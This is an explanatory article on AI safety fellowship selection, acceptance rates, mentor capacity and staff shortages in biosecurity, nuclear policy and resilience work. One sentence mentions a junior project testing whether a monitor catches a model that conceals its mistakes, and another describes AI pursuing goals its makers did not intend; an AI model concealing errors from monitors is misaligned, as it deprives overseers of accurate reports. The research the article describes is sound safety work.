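# Junior applicants in AI safety and staff shortages in other catastrophic-risk fields

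## The claim about crowded and understaffed fields, and the terms it uses

Catastrophic-risk work aims to prevent, or prepare for, disasters that could kill a large share of humanity or do lasting damage to civilisation. It includes AI safety, defence against the worst pandemics, nuclear policy, and preparation for global disasters in general. Some people who fund these fields or advise newcomers to them claim that far more junior people want posts in AI safety than the field takes on, and that other catastrophic-risk fields have useful work that nobody is doing. If both claims are true, some newcomers would do more good outside AI safety.

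*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), a forum post about what programmes write to rejected applicants, says that applicants for AI safety fellowships, courses and projects greatly outnumber the places. On shortages in other fields, Ajeya bets in *Ajeya's quick takes* that a number of generalists should probably move from AI safety and policy to biosecurity. Abbey, who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, also considers biosecurity neglected relative to AI safety. A generalist here is someone hired for operations, management, programme-building or founding projects rather than for a research specialism. Ajeya's advice is for people who are already good at such work, a group that does not obviously include a new graduate with one unfinished machine-learning project.

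An acceptance rate is the number of offers a programme makes divided by the number of applications it receives. The low rate at MATS, a well-known AI safety fellowship, therefore does not give the odds of getting at least one offer for someone who also applied to five other programmes. It also does not show that the rejected applicants were weak. The post on rejections counts "near misses" among them, people who would have fitted well had there been room. A reported staff shortage does not show that there are jobs for juniors, because the employer may want someone with fifteen years' experience or may have no money to hire anyone.

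### What people in the four fields do

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe, whether through misuse or because the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Technical researchers study how models behave and build ways to test, monitor and control them. Governance staff advise legislators, research the law or write internal policies at AI companies. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of published material on hiring, also includes operations staff, grantmakers and fieldbuilders, who run the programmes that bring new people in. A junior researcher usually starts with a short supervised project, such as testing whether a monitor catches a model that conceals its mistakes. This is possible because the field is young. In *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory tells applicants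 that a dedicated junior can reach the research frontier in months, because the literature is still shallow. This is an advertisement, and it is about learning the literature rather than finding a job, but the same claim would be implausible in arms control.

A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is the risk of a natural, accidental or deliberate biological event that does lasting damage to civilisation worldwide. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *Risk communication strategies for the very worst of cases*, gives the example of a severe pandemic from a natural or engineered pathogen. Most of public health deals with smaller harms. Abbey lists four defences that work against many pathogens at once: protective equipment such as masks; barriers and sterilisation in buildings; early-warning systems; and drugs or vaccines that developers can produce quickly once an outbreak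 begins. On the policy side, NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, runs tabletop exercises for decision-makers and measures national preparedness, according to its *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. Work on how AI changes biological risks and defences is called AIxBio. A junior might analyse genetic sequences from wastewater, test a mask design or draft a policy brief. Ajeya thinks a background in biology matters less than people assume, and names mechanical engineering, materials science and physics as useful.

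Nuclear policy covers efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, their use by states that have them, and the theft of weapons-usable material. Practitioners negotiate and verify treaties, study deterrence and accidental launch, and design procedures for crises. Foreign and defence ministries, national laboratories and international agencies do much of this work, and citizenship and security clearance requirements close many of their posts to outsiders. Think tanks and university centres do the rest, and their junior staff are typically research assistants, who might read satellite images of a missile site or help a senior colleague prepare testimony. XLab's summer fellowship also takes students and early-career researchers who want to work on nuclear security, either by itself or in combination with AI.

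Resilience work is preparation to keep people fed, supplied and governed through a global disaster, whatever its cause. Smoke from a nuclear war or ash and gas from a giant volcanic eruption could dim the sun and cut harvests for years, while a severe pandemic could keep power station operators at home. Researchers ask which foods people could still grow or manufacture, how fast production could expand, and what would happen if exporting countries closed their borders to trade. Planners then have to turn the answers into instructions a ministry could follow. A junior might model crop yields with less sunlight, or estimate the cost of converting an existing factory to food production.

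### People, mentors and money

A fellowship is a fixed-term programme, usually two to six months and often paid, that trains or tests people entering a field. MATS, for instance, provides research supervision, a stipend, a computing budget and office space to its fellows in Berkeley and London. A mentor is an experienced researcher or practitioner who supervises a fellow's project, for example by telling the fellow which experiment to abandon. Research managers help researchers plan, scope and finish projects without setting the research agenda.

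These roles matter because a programme can have too little of one input and plenty of another. The binding constraint is the only input that would raise output if the programme had more of it. For example, an imaginary fellowship with two hundred good applicants and ten mentors, each with time for two fellows, could take twenty fellows. One more mentor would raise that to twenty-two, but another hundred applicants would not change it. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, uses "bottleneck" in much the same sense, for the resource a field most needs to make progress.

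A field or organisation is talent-constrained when it has money to hire but cannot find people who meet its bar, and funding-constrained when it could hire suitable people but lacks the money. *Constraints on effective altruism*, a reference entry from the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, gives an example of each. Both organisations have ten staff and want to grow. One has $5 million a year and has searched for twelve months without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million, which barely covers its current staff, and has had to turn away several able people who contacted it unprompted.

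*Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2015, gives an older definition. It says a cause is short of a type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would create much more progress than a donation equal to that worker's salary. The charity tried a version of this test on four professors of biomedical research, asking how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two professors named sums in the millions. Four answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence. They also concern only exceptional researchers, and a laboratory head who would pay millions for such a person might pay nothing extra for an average recruit.

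80,000 Hours had decided by 2019 that "talent" was the wrong word, because fields run short of specific skills. An organisation can lack both money and a rare kind of specialist, or have enough of both and still be unable to grow because its managers have no time to supervise new staff. The charity adds that people with narrower profiles are harder to find, so a skill shortage may be evidence that most people cannot easily contribute. It estimates that a typical hiring process accepts between 1 and 10 percent of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire would still reject most of them.

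### The next person in

The marginal entrant is the next person to join a field, given everyone already in it. In a field of a hundred researchers, that is the 101st. Career advice should concern this person, and some of it does so explicitly. *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a forum discussion, includes the suggestion that the next three to five undecided generalists should go into biology, partly because AI's bottlenecks are in more specialized skills such as machine learning and diplomacy. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives reason to doubt this account of AI's bottlenecks. It describes operations roles as among the hardest in AI safety to fill, even though many openings for generalists seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom satisfy the employer. The evidence is anecdotal, but if it is right, a proven head of operations and a promising beginner are different marginal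 entrants and need different advice.

The counterfactual value of taking a role is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what would have happened otherwise. If the runner-up for a job would have done it nine-tenths as well, the person hired contributes the remaining tenth and frees the runner-up for other work, but gives up whatever they themselves would have done instead. If nobody else would have taken the job, the person hired contributes all of the job's value rather than a tenth. This difference explains much of the appeal of neglected fields.

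It also rests on diminishing returns, the tendency of each additional worker to add less than the one before when the other inputs stay fixed. If a problem has ten good projects, each of which one researcher can carry out, the tenth researcher takes on a project that would otherwise sit idle. When the hundredth arrives, every project already has nine or ten people on it. The newcomer can check results, speed up an experiment or try an eleventh idea that everybody else passed over, which may be worth doing but adds less than carrying out a whole project.

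The hundred researchers may still achieve a lot together. Suppose each of the ten good projects is worth 10 points and the ninety latecomers add 20 points between them. The total is 120 points, or 1.2 per researcher, but the latecomers add about 0.2 each. Someone who judges the field by its average would overestimate the value of adding one more researcher by a factor of five to six.

The example assumes a fixed list of projects, but research often uncovers new ones. XLab's organisers think AI safety has probably overlooked important questions. If so, the hundredth researcher might find an eleventh project that is better than the first ten. The example also treats researchers as interchangeable, but the strongest contributor to a crowded field may be one of the last to join.

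Because of diminishing returns, someone can regard AI as the greater danger and still send people to other fields. Ajeya puts existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, at about 20 to 30 percent from AI and 1 to 3 percent from biology. At the midpoints, AI is about twelve times as dangerous. On those numbers, moving to biosecurity does more good only if the person removes a share of the biological risk at least twelve times as large as the share of AI risk they would have removed by staying. Whether they can depends on how much one more person adds in each field, which the risk percentages don't measure. Ajeya thinks it plausible for some generalists, because biosecurity has straightforward projects that could make a large difference and still need people, while AI has few outside technical safety. The threshold is probably a little lower than twelve, since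 the biological figure leaves out AI systems that use bioweapons to seize power, and the same defences would help there. But Ajeya takes the biological figure largely from a colleague and disclaims expertise in the area.

### Three things people call a shortage

In the plainest sense, a field is understaffed if it has advertised vacancies. In its *Data Definitions*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a job as open if the position exists and has work attached, it could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. A job can meet this definition even if the employer has no difficulty filling it. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) points out that a healthy labour market always has some vacancies, just as full employment does not mean zero unemployment. A page of biosecurity job listings may therefore show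 only that organisations are hiring.

The situation is different when an employer has the money for a role, searches, and finds no suitable candidate. The Scottish Government's *Employer Skills Survey 2024* recorded nearly four times as many vacancies as skill shortages of this kind. Employers in Scotland reported 74,700 vacancies. They described 32,700 of these as hard to fill, and attributed 20,000 to a lack of applicants with the right skills, knowledge or experience. Some employers with hard-to-fill posts blamed a lack of interest in the work, and some blamed the poor terms they were offering.

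The definition of a shortage should therefore include pay. *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) defines a labour shortage as a situation in which firms would hire more workers than they can find at the wage they currently pay. Ordinarily the wage then rises until the gap closes. Arrow showed that if demand keeps growing, the wage can keep rising indefinitely without closing the gap. In the simplest case, with a single market, if demand grows by *e* posts a year and rising pay closes a fraction *r* of the gap per year, the shortage settles at *e*/*r* posts. With 20 new posts a year and *r* at one half, 40 posts stay empty for as long as the growth lasts.

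Small non-profits have reason to raise pay slowly, which makes *r* small. 80,000 Hours describes an organisation with ten equally paid staff that must offer 10 percent more to attract an eleventh. If it gives everyone the same rise out of fairness, the new hire costs it 2.1 times the old salary. So an employer can sincerely want to fill a post and still decline to pay what would fill it. Barnow and colleagues advise looking at what employers do, because one that is truly short of people will usually recruit more widely, train people, relax the entry requirements or improve the offer. They studied four American occupations in which the press or earlier research had pointed to shortages, and found no current shortage in any of them, though the study took place during a severe recession.

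Finally, some useful work has no job attached to it. Barnow and colleagues borrow the phrase "social demand shortage" from Arrow and the economist William Capron to describe a market that supplies fewer workers in an occupation than society would like. Vacancy surveys can't detect this when no employer is trying to hire. For example, a country with no plan for feeding itself through a year without summer may need a dozen people to write one, but not advertise any jobs. Someone first has to find the money, define the job and set up an organisation to house it, which is a lot to ask of someone looking for a first job. Ajeya suggests that generalists do work largely of this sort, by helping a team of funders start and expand organisations that work on pathogen detection, mask stockpiles and sterilisation.

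## How thousands of AI safety applications become a few places

MATS planned its largest programme to date for summer 2026, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and has analysed how it chose the fellows. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.7 percent. Most other programmes give only totals, so MATS's analysis is the best source on where applicants drop out and why.

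In earlier MATS cohorts, each research group reviewed its own applicants. In 2026, MATS reviewed everyone centrally first. Applicants chose one or more broad tracks, such as theory or policy, and those who advanced then applied to streams, which are research agendas led by one or more mentors. Applicants may try for any number of tracks or streams, and MATS compares the process to approaching PhD supervisors.

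### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

In the first stage, a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) read each applicant's background, experience and motivation. It removed those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard and suggested suitable streams for the rest. In total, 1,991 people, or 90.4 percent, passed this stage. Those removed were about a tenth of all the applicants who did not get an offer.

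The second stage did most of the cutting. A language model marked the applications against written criteria, and for the empirical track, where fellows run experiments on AI systems, MATS combined the marks into one composite score:

- composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

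Mathematics therefore makes up 7 percent of the total and machine-learning engineering 17.5 percent. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was adjacent, and 0.60 if it was distant. A physicist with a perfect research record in an unrelated area would lose 40 percent of that mark, or 20 percent of the total score. A good researcher from a distant field can therefore get a low total score, as a weak researcher can.

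After this stage 804 people remained, according to MATS's stage-by-stage table, though its summary of the process describes them as roughly the top 600 by composite. Part of the difference probably comes from people who advanced by other routes. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* lists 133 applicants who advanced because the language model had recommended them for particular streams, and 14 who advanced because they did very well on a coding test. Mentors later ranked 5 of those 14, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced in the ordinary way. The groups are tiny, but the cut-off seems to exclude some people mentors would want. Nobody knows how many, because mentors never assessed most of the applicants below it.

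The streams ran the third stage. At least one stream showed interest in 519 of the 804 applicants, usually by inviting them to an interview or a work test, which is a short sample of the job. Mentors then ranked 189 people. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

Those 63 are the clearest near misses in the data, because a mentor had ranked each of them. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* treats ranking as a better sign of approval than an offer, because cohort size limits offers but not rankings. With room for everyone ranked, MATS would have accepted 8.6 percent of applicants instead of 5.7. That is still a low rate, though the 189 ranked applicants may undercount the suitable people, since a mentor with time for two fellows has little reason to rank fifteen.

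Composite scores agreed only moderately with mentors' choices. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher composite than a randomly chosen unranked one about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Over all empirical applicants the figure is 82 percent, but much of that reflects the cut-off, which kept low scorers from reaching the mentors. Mentors also differed in what they favoured. Those in streams that study the inner workings of models favoured mathematics and relevant research, while those in streams on how to supervise and restrain AI systems favoured software engineering and soft skills. These results describe agreement about whom to admit and don't show who later does good research.

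The figures by track look like this:

| Track | Applied | Reached mentors | Ranked | Offers | Offers per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |

The rows overlap because applicants could choose more than one track. The 2,203 applicants made 3,465 track choices, and the offers column adds up to 186 although MATS made only 126 offers. Someone who chose both empirical and theory and got an offer from an empirical stream is counted in the offers column of both rows. So 5.2 percent is the share of people interested in theory who got an offer from any MATS stream. The chance of getting a place to do theory could be much lower.

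About a quarter of the applicants had applied to MATS before. According to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2 percent of these returning applicants, against 6.2 percent of first-timers. Returning applicants may have improved, or learned how to write a stronger application. People who came close last time also probably reapply more often than people who failed at the first screen, so the gap doesn't show that reapplying would double a rejected beginner's chances. Still, the rate for a single round understates the share of people who eventually get in.

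### Rates at other programmes

Pivotal runs a nine-week research fellowship in London with about 25 fellows per cohort. It says it accepts around 3 percent of applicants and that similar programmes accept 1 to 5 percent.

Policy fellowships can be far more selective. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants in 2025, or about 0.5 percent (IAPS, 2025). GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships in 2025 and had 81 fellows, or 74 according to the director's introduction to the same annual report (GovAI, 2026). Either number gives a rate between 0.4 and 0.5 percent. These figures count fellows, so the acceptance rates will be a little higher if some people turned down offers.

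Together the two policy programmes drew about 23,600 applications for 110 places, while MATS drew less than a tenth as many for 126 offers. One likely reason is that far more people can plausibly apply to the policy programmes. IAPS tells applicants that it expects no technical expertise and doesn't require policy experience, whereas someone who has never written code can see that most MATS streams are not for them. The number of rejections from policy fellowships is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a good programmer to find a technical place.

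There is less evidence for some well-known programmes. Anthropic, the AI company, says that more than 200 people have gone through its fellowship since early 2025, but its announcement doesn't give the number of applicants, so the acceptance rate can't be calculated. One successful applicant to ERA, a paid in-person fellowship, blogs as yeedrag and recalls that perhaps 20 percent of applicants reached the second round, 3 percent reached the final round and 1 percent received an offer. The same blogger gives an acceptance rate of about 18 percent for the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, which matches applicants with mentors for research projects. SPAR is online and unpaid, so it is no substitute for people who want a salary and an office in London or Berkeley, and a commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* objects to putting it in the same class as ERA.

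A lower acceptance rate does not always mean that a programme is harder for a given person to get into. The blogger got into ERA, which accepted roughly 1 percent of applicants, but was rejected by MATS, where the rumoured rate was 8 percent. Programmes also differ in whom they count as applicants. If MATS counted only those who reached the mentor stage, its acceptance rate would be nearly 16 percent.

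In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek found that many technical research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. She also expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete such programmes in 2026, a large intake for a small field and more than a newcomer would guess from the acceptance rates alone. Those rates come from her own research, which she had not yet published, so readers can't check which programmes she included.

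A reader of Pivotal's post *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* asked whether competition was getting steadily worse. Pivotal's rough guess was that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had barely changed in two years, because places had grown along with interest. Pivotal itself went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. GovAI's figures are consistent with this guess. Its applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000 in a year, but the number of fellows rose by 125 percent, from about 36 to 81, so the share who got in went up slightly. These are only two programmes, though, and even at a constant acceptance rate, getting in can become harder if the new applicants are stronger than the old ones.

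### One person, several applications

Acceptance rates also exaggerate scarcity because one person can apply to several programmes. Ten programmes that each received 2,000 applications for 40 places would each accept 2 percent. If the average person applied to five of them, the 20,000 applications would come from only 4,000 people. With 400 places in total, and nobody taking more than one, 10 percent of those people would get in somewhere.

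The result depends heavily on how many applications people send:

| Applications per person | Different people | Share who get a place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 2% |
| 3 | about 6,700 | 6% |
| 5 | 4,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 20% |

An average can also mislead someone who applies to only one fellowship, because it includes people who apply to many. Suppose that half of the 4,000 people send one application each, the other half send nine each, and every application is equally likely to succeed. The first group then gets 40 places, enough for 2 percent of its members, and the second gets 360, enough for 18 percent.

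In practice, some applications are more likely to succeed than others, and a person rejected once is more likely to be rejected again. Figures from SPAR, where applicants choose projects and each mentor judges them separately, show this within a single programme. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13 percent of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 20 percent of those who applied to three to five and 33 percent of those who applied to six to ten. If the first group sent 1.5 applications on average, and every further application had the same independent chance, about 52 percent of people who sent eight would get a place. The actual rate was lower, probably because later applications go to projects that suit the person less well, and because an applicant whom one mentor finds too inexperienced will often strike the next mentor the same way.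 The groups also differ, since people who apply to more projects may be keener or better prepared to begin with.

Applicants' chances can be uneven. On MATS's empirical track, the three-fifths of applicants with the lowest composite scores almost never reached the mentors, while nearly everyone in the top fifth did. The reader who questioned Pivotal had guessed at this pattern, in which a minority each have a substantial chance and the majority have almost none. Pivotal agrees that its 3.5 percent is not any particular person's probability, and uses the point to encourage people who underrate themselves. But it also means that some people's chances are lower than 3.5 percent, and five applications will not bring them to 10 percent if all five programmes want research experience they don't have.

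The blogger alone added seven applications to the field's total. They spent about 61 hours on these and received three offers. Two programmes rejected them, one had not yet decided, and they withdrew from another before its final interview. They took part in SPAR and later chose Astra, a fellowship in Berkeley, over ERA, which could then presumably offer the place to somebody else. Three offers is not typical, and people who do this well are also more likely to blog about their applications.

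Some people complete more than one fellowship, which lowers the corrected figure again. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a study of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that 21.5 percent had done at least one other over their careers so far, not within a single year. If 40 of the 400 places in the example went to people who already had another of those places, only 360 people would get in, or 9 percent instead of 10.

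None of these sources gives the number of different people who apply across the whole field, so the share who get a place is unknown. GovAI's 18,000 applications allow a rough estimate. If they came from 18,000 different people, and the number has not fallen since, 2,000 to 2,500 places a year would be enough for at most 11 to 14 percent of applicants. That ceiling would be higher if some people applied to more than one GovAI round, and the actual share would be lower if others applied only elsewhere.

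### Places that stay empty

Even so, Zurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. This claim also draws on her unpublished research, and she does not name the programmes or give the number of empty places. In governance, she identified 15 to 20 fellowships, most of them with plenty of applications, and at least a few left places unfilled. She thinks they may have had trouble finding applicants who met the basic requirements.

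IAPS's plans suggest that she is right, at least about the attitude of programmes. According to *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, the institute expects to select up to 45 fellows, but the final number will depend on the make-up and quality of the applicant pool. IAPS does not assume it can fill all 45 places, even though it recently had over 5,600 applicants for 29.

Places may also go unfilled for reasons other than low applicant quality. Many places belong to a particular project, and some projects attract far more applicants than others. SPAR's most popular project in autumn 2025 attracted 249 applications and its least popular attracted five. Applicants turned down by one project may not suit another, since a mentor who needs a lawyer can't take a machine-learning engineer instead. Reviewers also make mistakes. With thousands of forms and a few minutes for each, they may reject suitable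 people and then conclude that none remain. And when someone with several offers withdraws late, there may be no time to find a replacement.

How much difference an applicant makes by taking a place depends heavily on whether the programme fills up. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list, so a successful applicant there mostly displaces someone whom a mentor had also approved. A programme with empty places can accept someone who meets its standard without turning anyone else away.

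Programmes with waiting lists could pass candidates to any that have spare places. Zurek suggests that applicants who narrowly miss out could go straight to the second round elsewhere, and the post on rejections proposes direct hand-offs between organisations. The post also expresses doubt that programmes trust one another's judgement enough or have the staff time, and says people tailor their applications so much that it can be hard to tell where else they would fit. MATS and Astra already accept the same coding-test scores and references. The harder problem is that the candidates may not suit the spare places. Of the 189 applicants whom MATS's mentors ranked, 147 had chosen the empirical track and only 30 had chosen policy and strategy, while Zurek's most specific evidence of empty places comes from governance.

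## How mentor time limits the number of researchers trained

MATS's mentors approved more applicants than the programme had room for, so a lack of suitable people did not limit its size. The usual explanation for the limit is that too few experienced researchers have time to supervise. Most of the evidence for this comes from interviews that John Teichman of MATS Research conducted with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They came from AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, funding organisations and government bodies.

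According to Teichman, a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need very little supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute at once. They also rely heavily on references from people they trust, such as known AI safety researchers, and give little weight to those from professors, who routinely call their students brilliant. A beginner who can't find a mentor misses out on both the training and the reference.

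Teichman reports impressions without counts, so readers can't tell how many interviewees complained about supervision. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the interviews concerned governance. MATS also had an interest in the answer, since it runs a mentoring programme and asked for donations in the same post. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion but relies heavily on MATS's publications, including this study, so its agreement adds little evidence. It also cites research by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, that suggests the same conclusion.

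### A model of mentor capacity

Suppose there are *J* suitable juniors and *M* mentors, and each mentor can take *k* juniors. Then:

people trained = min(*J*, *kM*)

The number trained is the smaller of the supply of suitable juniors (*J*) and the supply of supervised places. For summer 2026, MATS plans to have 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so *k* is 1.2 fellows per mentor. Its mentors ranked 189 people, which is a rough value for *J*. Since 120 is less than 189, another 1,000 applicants would not increase the number trained, while ten more mentors would increase it by twelve. Adding mentors beyond about 158 would have no further effect, because everyone ranked would already have a place.

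The ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor is an average from one programme, and mentors might be able to take more. MATS expects mentors to spend at least one hour a week with each fellow. Over the ten weeks of its autumn 2026 programme, a mentor with 1.2 fellows would spend at least 12 hours on them, which seems less than a person could manage. But some mentors spend far more than the minimum, and some streams have several mentors, which lowers the ratio. The waiting list is evidence that places are scarce, but a shortage of money or desks could also produce it, because MATS has to pay for each fellow's stipend and office space. The evidence that mentor time is the limit comes mainly from the interviews.

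The value of *k* also depends on the kind of training the mentor provides. Neel Nanda, who leads a MATS stream, planned to take about 32 people through a five-week online phase and then keep some of them for the full programme, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). One stream can evidently train 32 people for a few weeks, but its mentor can't supervise 32 full research projects.

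A larger pool of applicants can reduce the number trained, because MATS's mentors spend some of their own time on selection. Suppose a mentor has 30 hours for a programme, and each fellow takes 12. The mentor can supervise two fellows if selection takes 6 hours, but only one if it takes 12. MATS's central screening spares mentors some of the selection work.

The formula also treats all juniors as interchangeable. Suppose a programme has 20 places in technical research with 30 suitable applicants, and 10 places in policy with only 5. It has 35 suitable applicants for 30 places, but it trains only 25 people. Applicants are somewhat flexible about which stream they join, though. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* shows that of the 108 people who accepted offers for summer 2026, 37 percent joined their first-choice stream and 22 percent joined one they had ranked fourth or lower.

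### How quickly the number of mentors can grow

New mentors come largely from the people whom earlier mentors trained. Suppose that each year a share *s* of the people trained become mentors and a share *d* of existing mentors leave. While suitable juniors outnumber places, *M* mentors train *kM* people, of whom *skM* become mentors, and *dM* mentors leave. The number of mentors therefore grows each year by:

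growth rate = *sk* − *d*

The number of applicants does not appear in this formula. If *k* = 2, *s* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.1, a field with 100 mentors trains 200 people in a year, gains 20 new mentors and loses 10 old ones, so it ends the year with 110. At 10 percent growth a year, the number of mentors doubles in a little over seven years, whether 500 or 50,000 people apply.

Small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal:

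| Juniors per mentor per year (*k*) | Share who become mentors (*s*) | Share of mentors who leave (*d*) | Annual growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% | Never |
| 1.2 | 10% | 10% | 2% | 35 years |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 7 years |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 15% | 5 years |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 4 years |

The values of *s* and *d* are invented for illustration, but a *k* of 2 is plausible. MATS ran a summer and an autumn programme in 2026, and someone who mentored 1.2 fellows in each would train 2.4 in the year. The formula overstates how quickly fellows become mentors, since few people can supervise others as soon as they finish a fellowship. If new mentors needed three more years of experience, growth in the main example would fall from 10 percent to about 6.5 percent.

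A field can therefore turn away many junior applicants now and still be short of senior people in ten years. Some people conclude that competition for places is a sign that the field is neglected. Places are scarce because mentors are scarce, so a person who gets in and later teaches others adds the mentoring that the field most lacks.

This is a good argument for training more mentors, but a weaker one for any particular applicant. If the runner-up was just as likely to become a mentor, the expected number of mentors is the same whichever of them gets the place. An applicant with a 30 percent chance of becoming a mentor who displaces someone with a 10 percent chance adds 0.2 mentors on average, who would train 0.4 people a year at *k* = 2. The argument is therefore stronger for applicants who want to teach, or who need so little supervision that a mentor can take an extra person.

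A future shortage of mentors is not certain either. If even 5 percent of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows whom Zurek expected in 2026 became mentors, there would be 100 to 125 more mentors, about as many as MATS used in its largest programme. If the shortage persists despite intakes of this size, one likely reason is that experienced researchers prefer doing research to supervising it, a preference that training more juniors won't change.

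### Research managers and other ways round the limit

Research managers can make a mentor's time go further. According to *What I like about MATS and research management*, MATS mentors and fellows by default meet for 30 minutes a week and discuss only the research. The research manager helps with everything else, such as keeping the fellow on schedule and supporting their job applications. In *About my job research manager*, a senior research manager describes weekly meetings with each fellow to talk through results, plan experiments and look for flaws in proposals. They also work out what the fellow needs to ask the mentor, which helps when the mentor has only half an hour.

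Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, estimates how much research management adds to fellows' output. Fellows say it helps them get 18 percent more done on average, so a manager with about six fellows would add 1.08 times the output of an average fellow. Filan considers it plausible but not obvious that these numbers can be taken at face value. They are based on fellows' guesses about how they would have done without help, and one former fellow put the gain at over 100 percent.

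The 18 percent also measures how much each fellow produces, while *k* is the number of fellows. *k* rises only if mentors use the time they save to take on more people. A mentor with three hours a week can take two fellows if each needs 90 minutes. If a research manager reduces the time each fellow needs to an hour, the mentor can take three, and growth in the earlier example doubles from 10 to 20 percent a year. MATS's figures don't show whether mentors use the saved time to take on more fellows or to do their own research.

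Research managers are also particularly difficult to find, according to Zurek, although a good one need not be a great researcher. They do need enough technical knowledge to give useful feedback, and MATS says many have advanced degrees in fields such as computer science or physics. They also need managers. A senior research manager at MATS leads three or four others, and one who wrote about the job had to halve the number of fellows they looked after when they took on this role.

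In response to worries about scarce mentors, 80,000 Hours says people can enter the field through a PhD or a software engineering job, which it already recommends ahead of fellowships. A PhD student learns from a professor and an engineer from an employer, so neither needs one of the field's few mentors at the start. If they can't find an AI safety job, they still have skills that other employers want.

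This answer works well for training but is less complete for hiring. Applicants from ordinary PhD programmes may have the kind of reference that Teichman's interviewees discount. Engineers have a clearer advantage for jobs building safety measures into a company's products, because these require skills that people usually acquire over years in industry. But the leading AI companies fill many of those jobs from their existing engineering staff, so an engineer may have to join in another role first.

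Some people also learn without a mentor. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 24 percent of fellows said they might have done independent research without a mentor if they had not joined the programme, and 13 percent said they might have done it with one. Fellows rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10, but only 38 percent considered mentorship the most valuable part of the programme.

Teichman found that a few large organisations had clear capacity to grow but could not hire because of internal rules on headcount, so mentor time was not what limited them. For example, if an organisation has ten supervisors who could each take two juniors, but may fill only twelve posts, an eleventh supervisor would not let it hire more people, but changing the rules could add eight jobs.

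### The shortage of generalists

A shortage of operations staff can also limit research at growing organisations. Zurek's interviews with five senior operations professionals, along with other unpublished evidence, suggested that heads of operations and chiefs of staff are especially scarce. Hiring a good one might allow an organisation to take on several more researchers.

Organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside the field. Programme managers are harder to recruit this way because they often need to know who works on what and which projects matter. Zurek says employers looking for senior operations staff tend to find either committed juniors or experienced people with little attachment to the mission. University group organisers would be natural recruits for fieldbuilding, but most want to become researchers, partly because technical jobs tend to pay better.

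Christopher Clay argues that the way the field trains people has contributed to this shortage. Clay knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for non-researchers, and each accepted at most 2 percent of applicants. Many people who now run organisations or do advocacy first had to prove themselves as researchers, so they may be working in their second-best skill. Others who narrowly miss a research place might have been excellent at government work but may never think of trying it. A research fellowship also lets people show commitment to the cause, even when they apply for jobs that involve no research, while an experienced manager from a technology company has no equivalent way to show it.

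One person with long hiring experience disagreed about managers. They said they could teach a researcher to manage people adequately, but could not teach someone with only a business degree enough about the technology to set priorities. Clay accepted the point. It is a good reason to prefer researchers to lead technical teams, but it has little bearing on who should run the accounts or organise a fellowship.

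Organisations also have a reason not to train junior generalists. A failed research project mostly wastes the fellow's and mentor's time, whereas a payroll mistake can leave the whole staff unpaid. Many generalist vacancies are therefore of little use to beginners. Generalist training has started to expand, with a field-building track at Astra and field-building projects in MATS's autumn 2026 programme.

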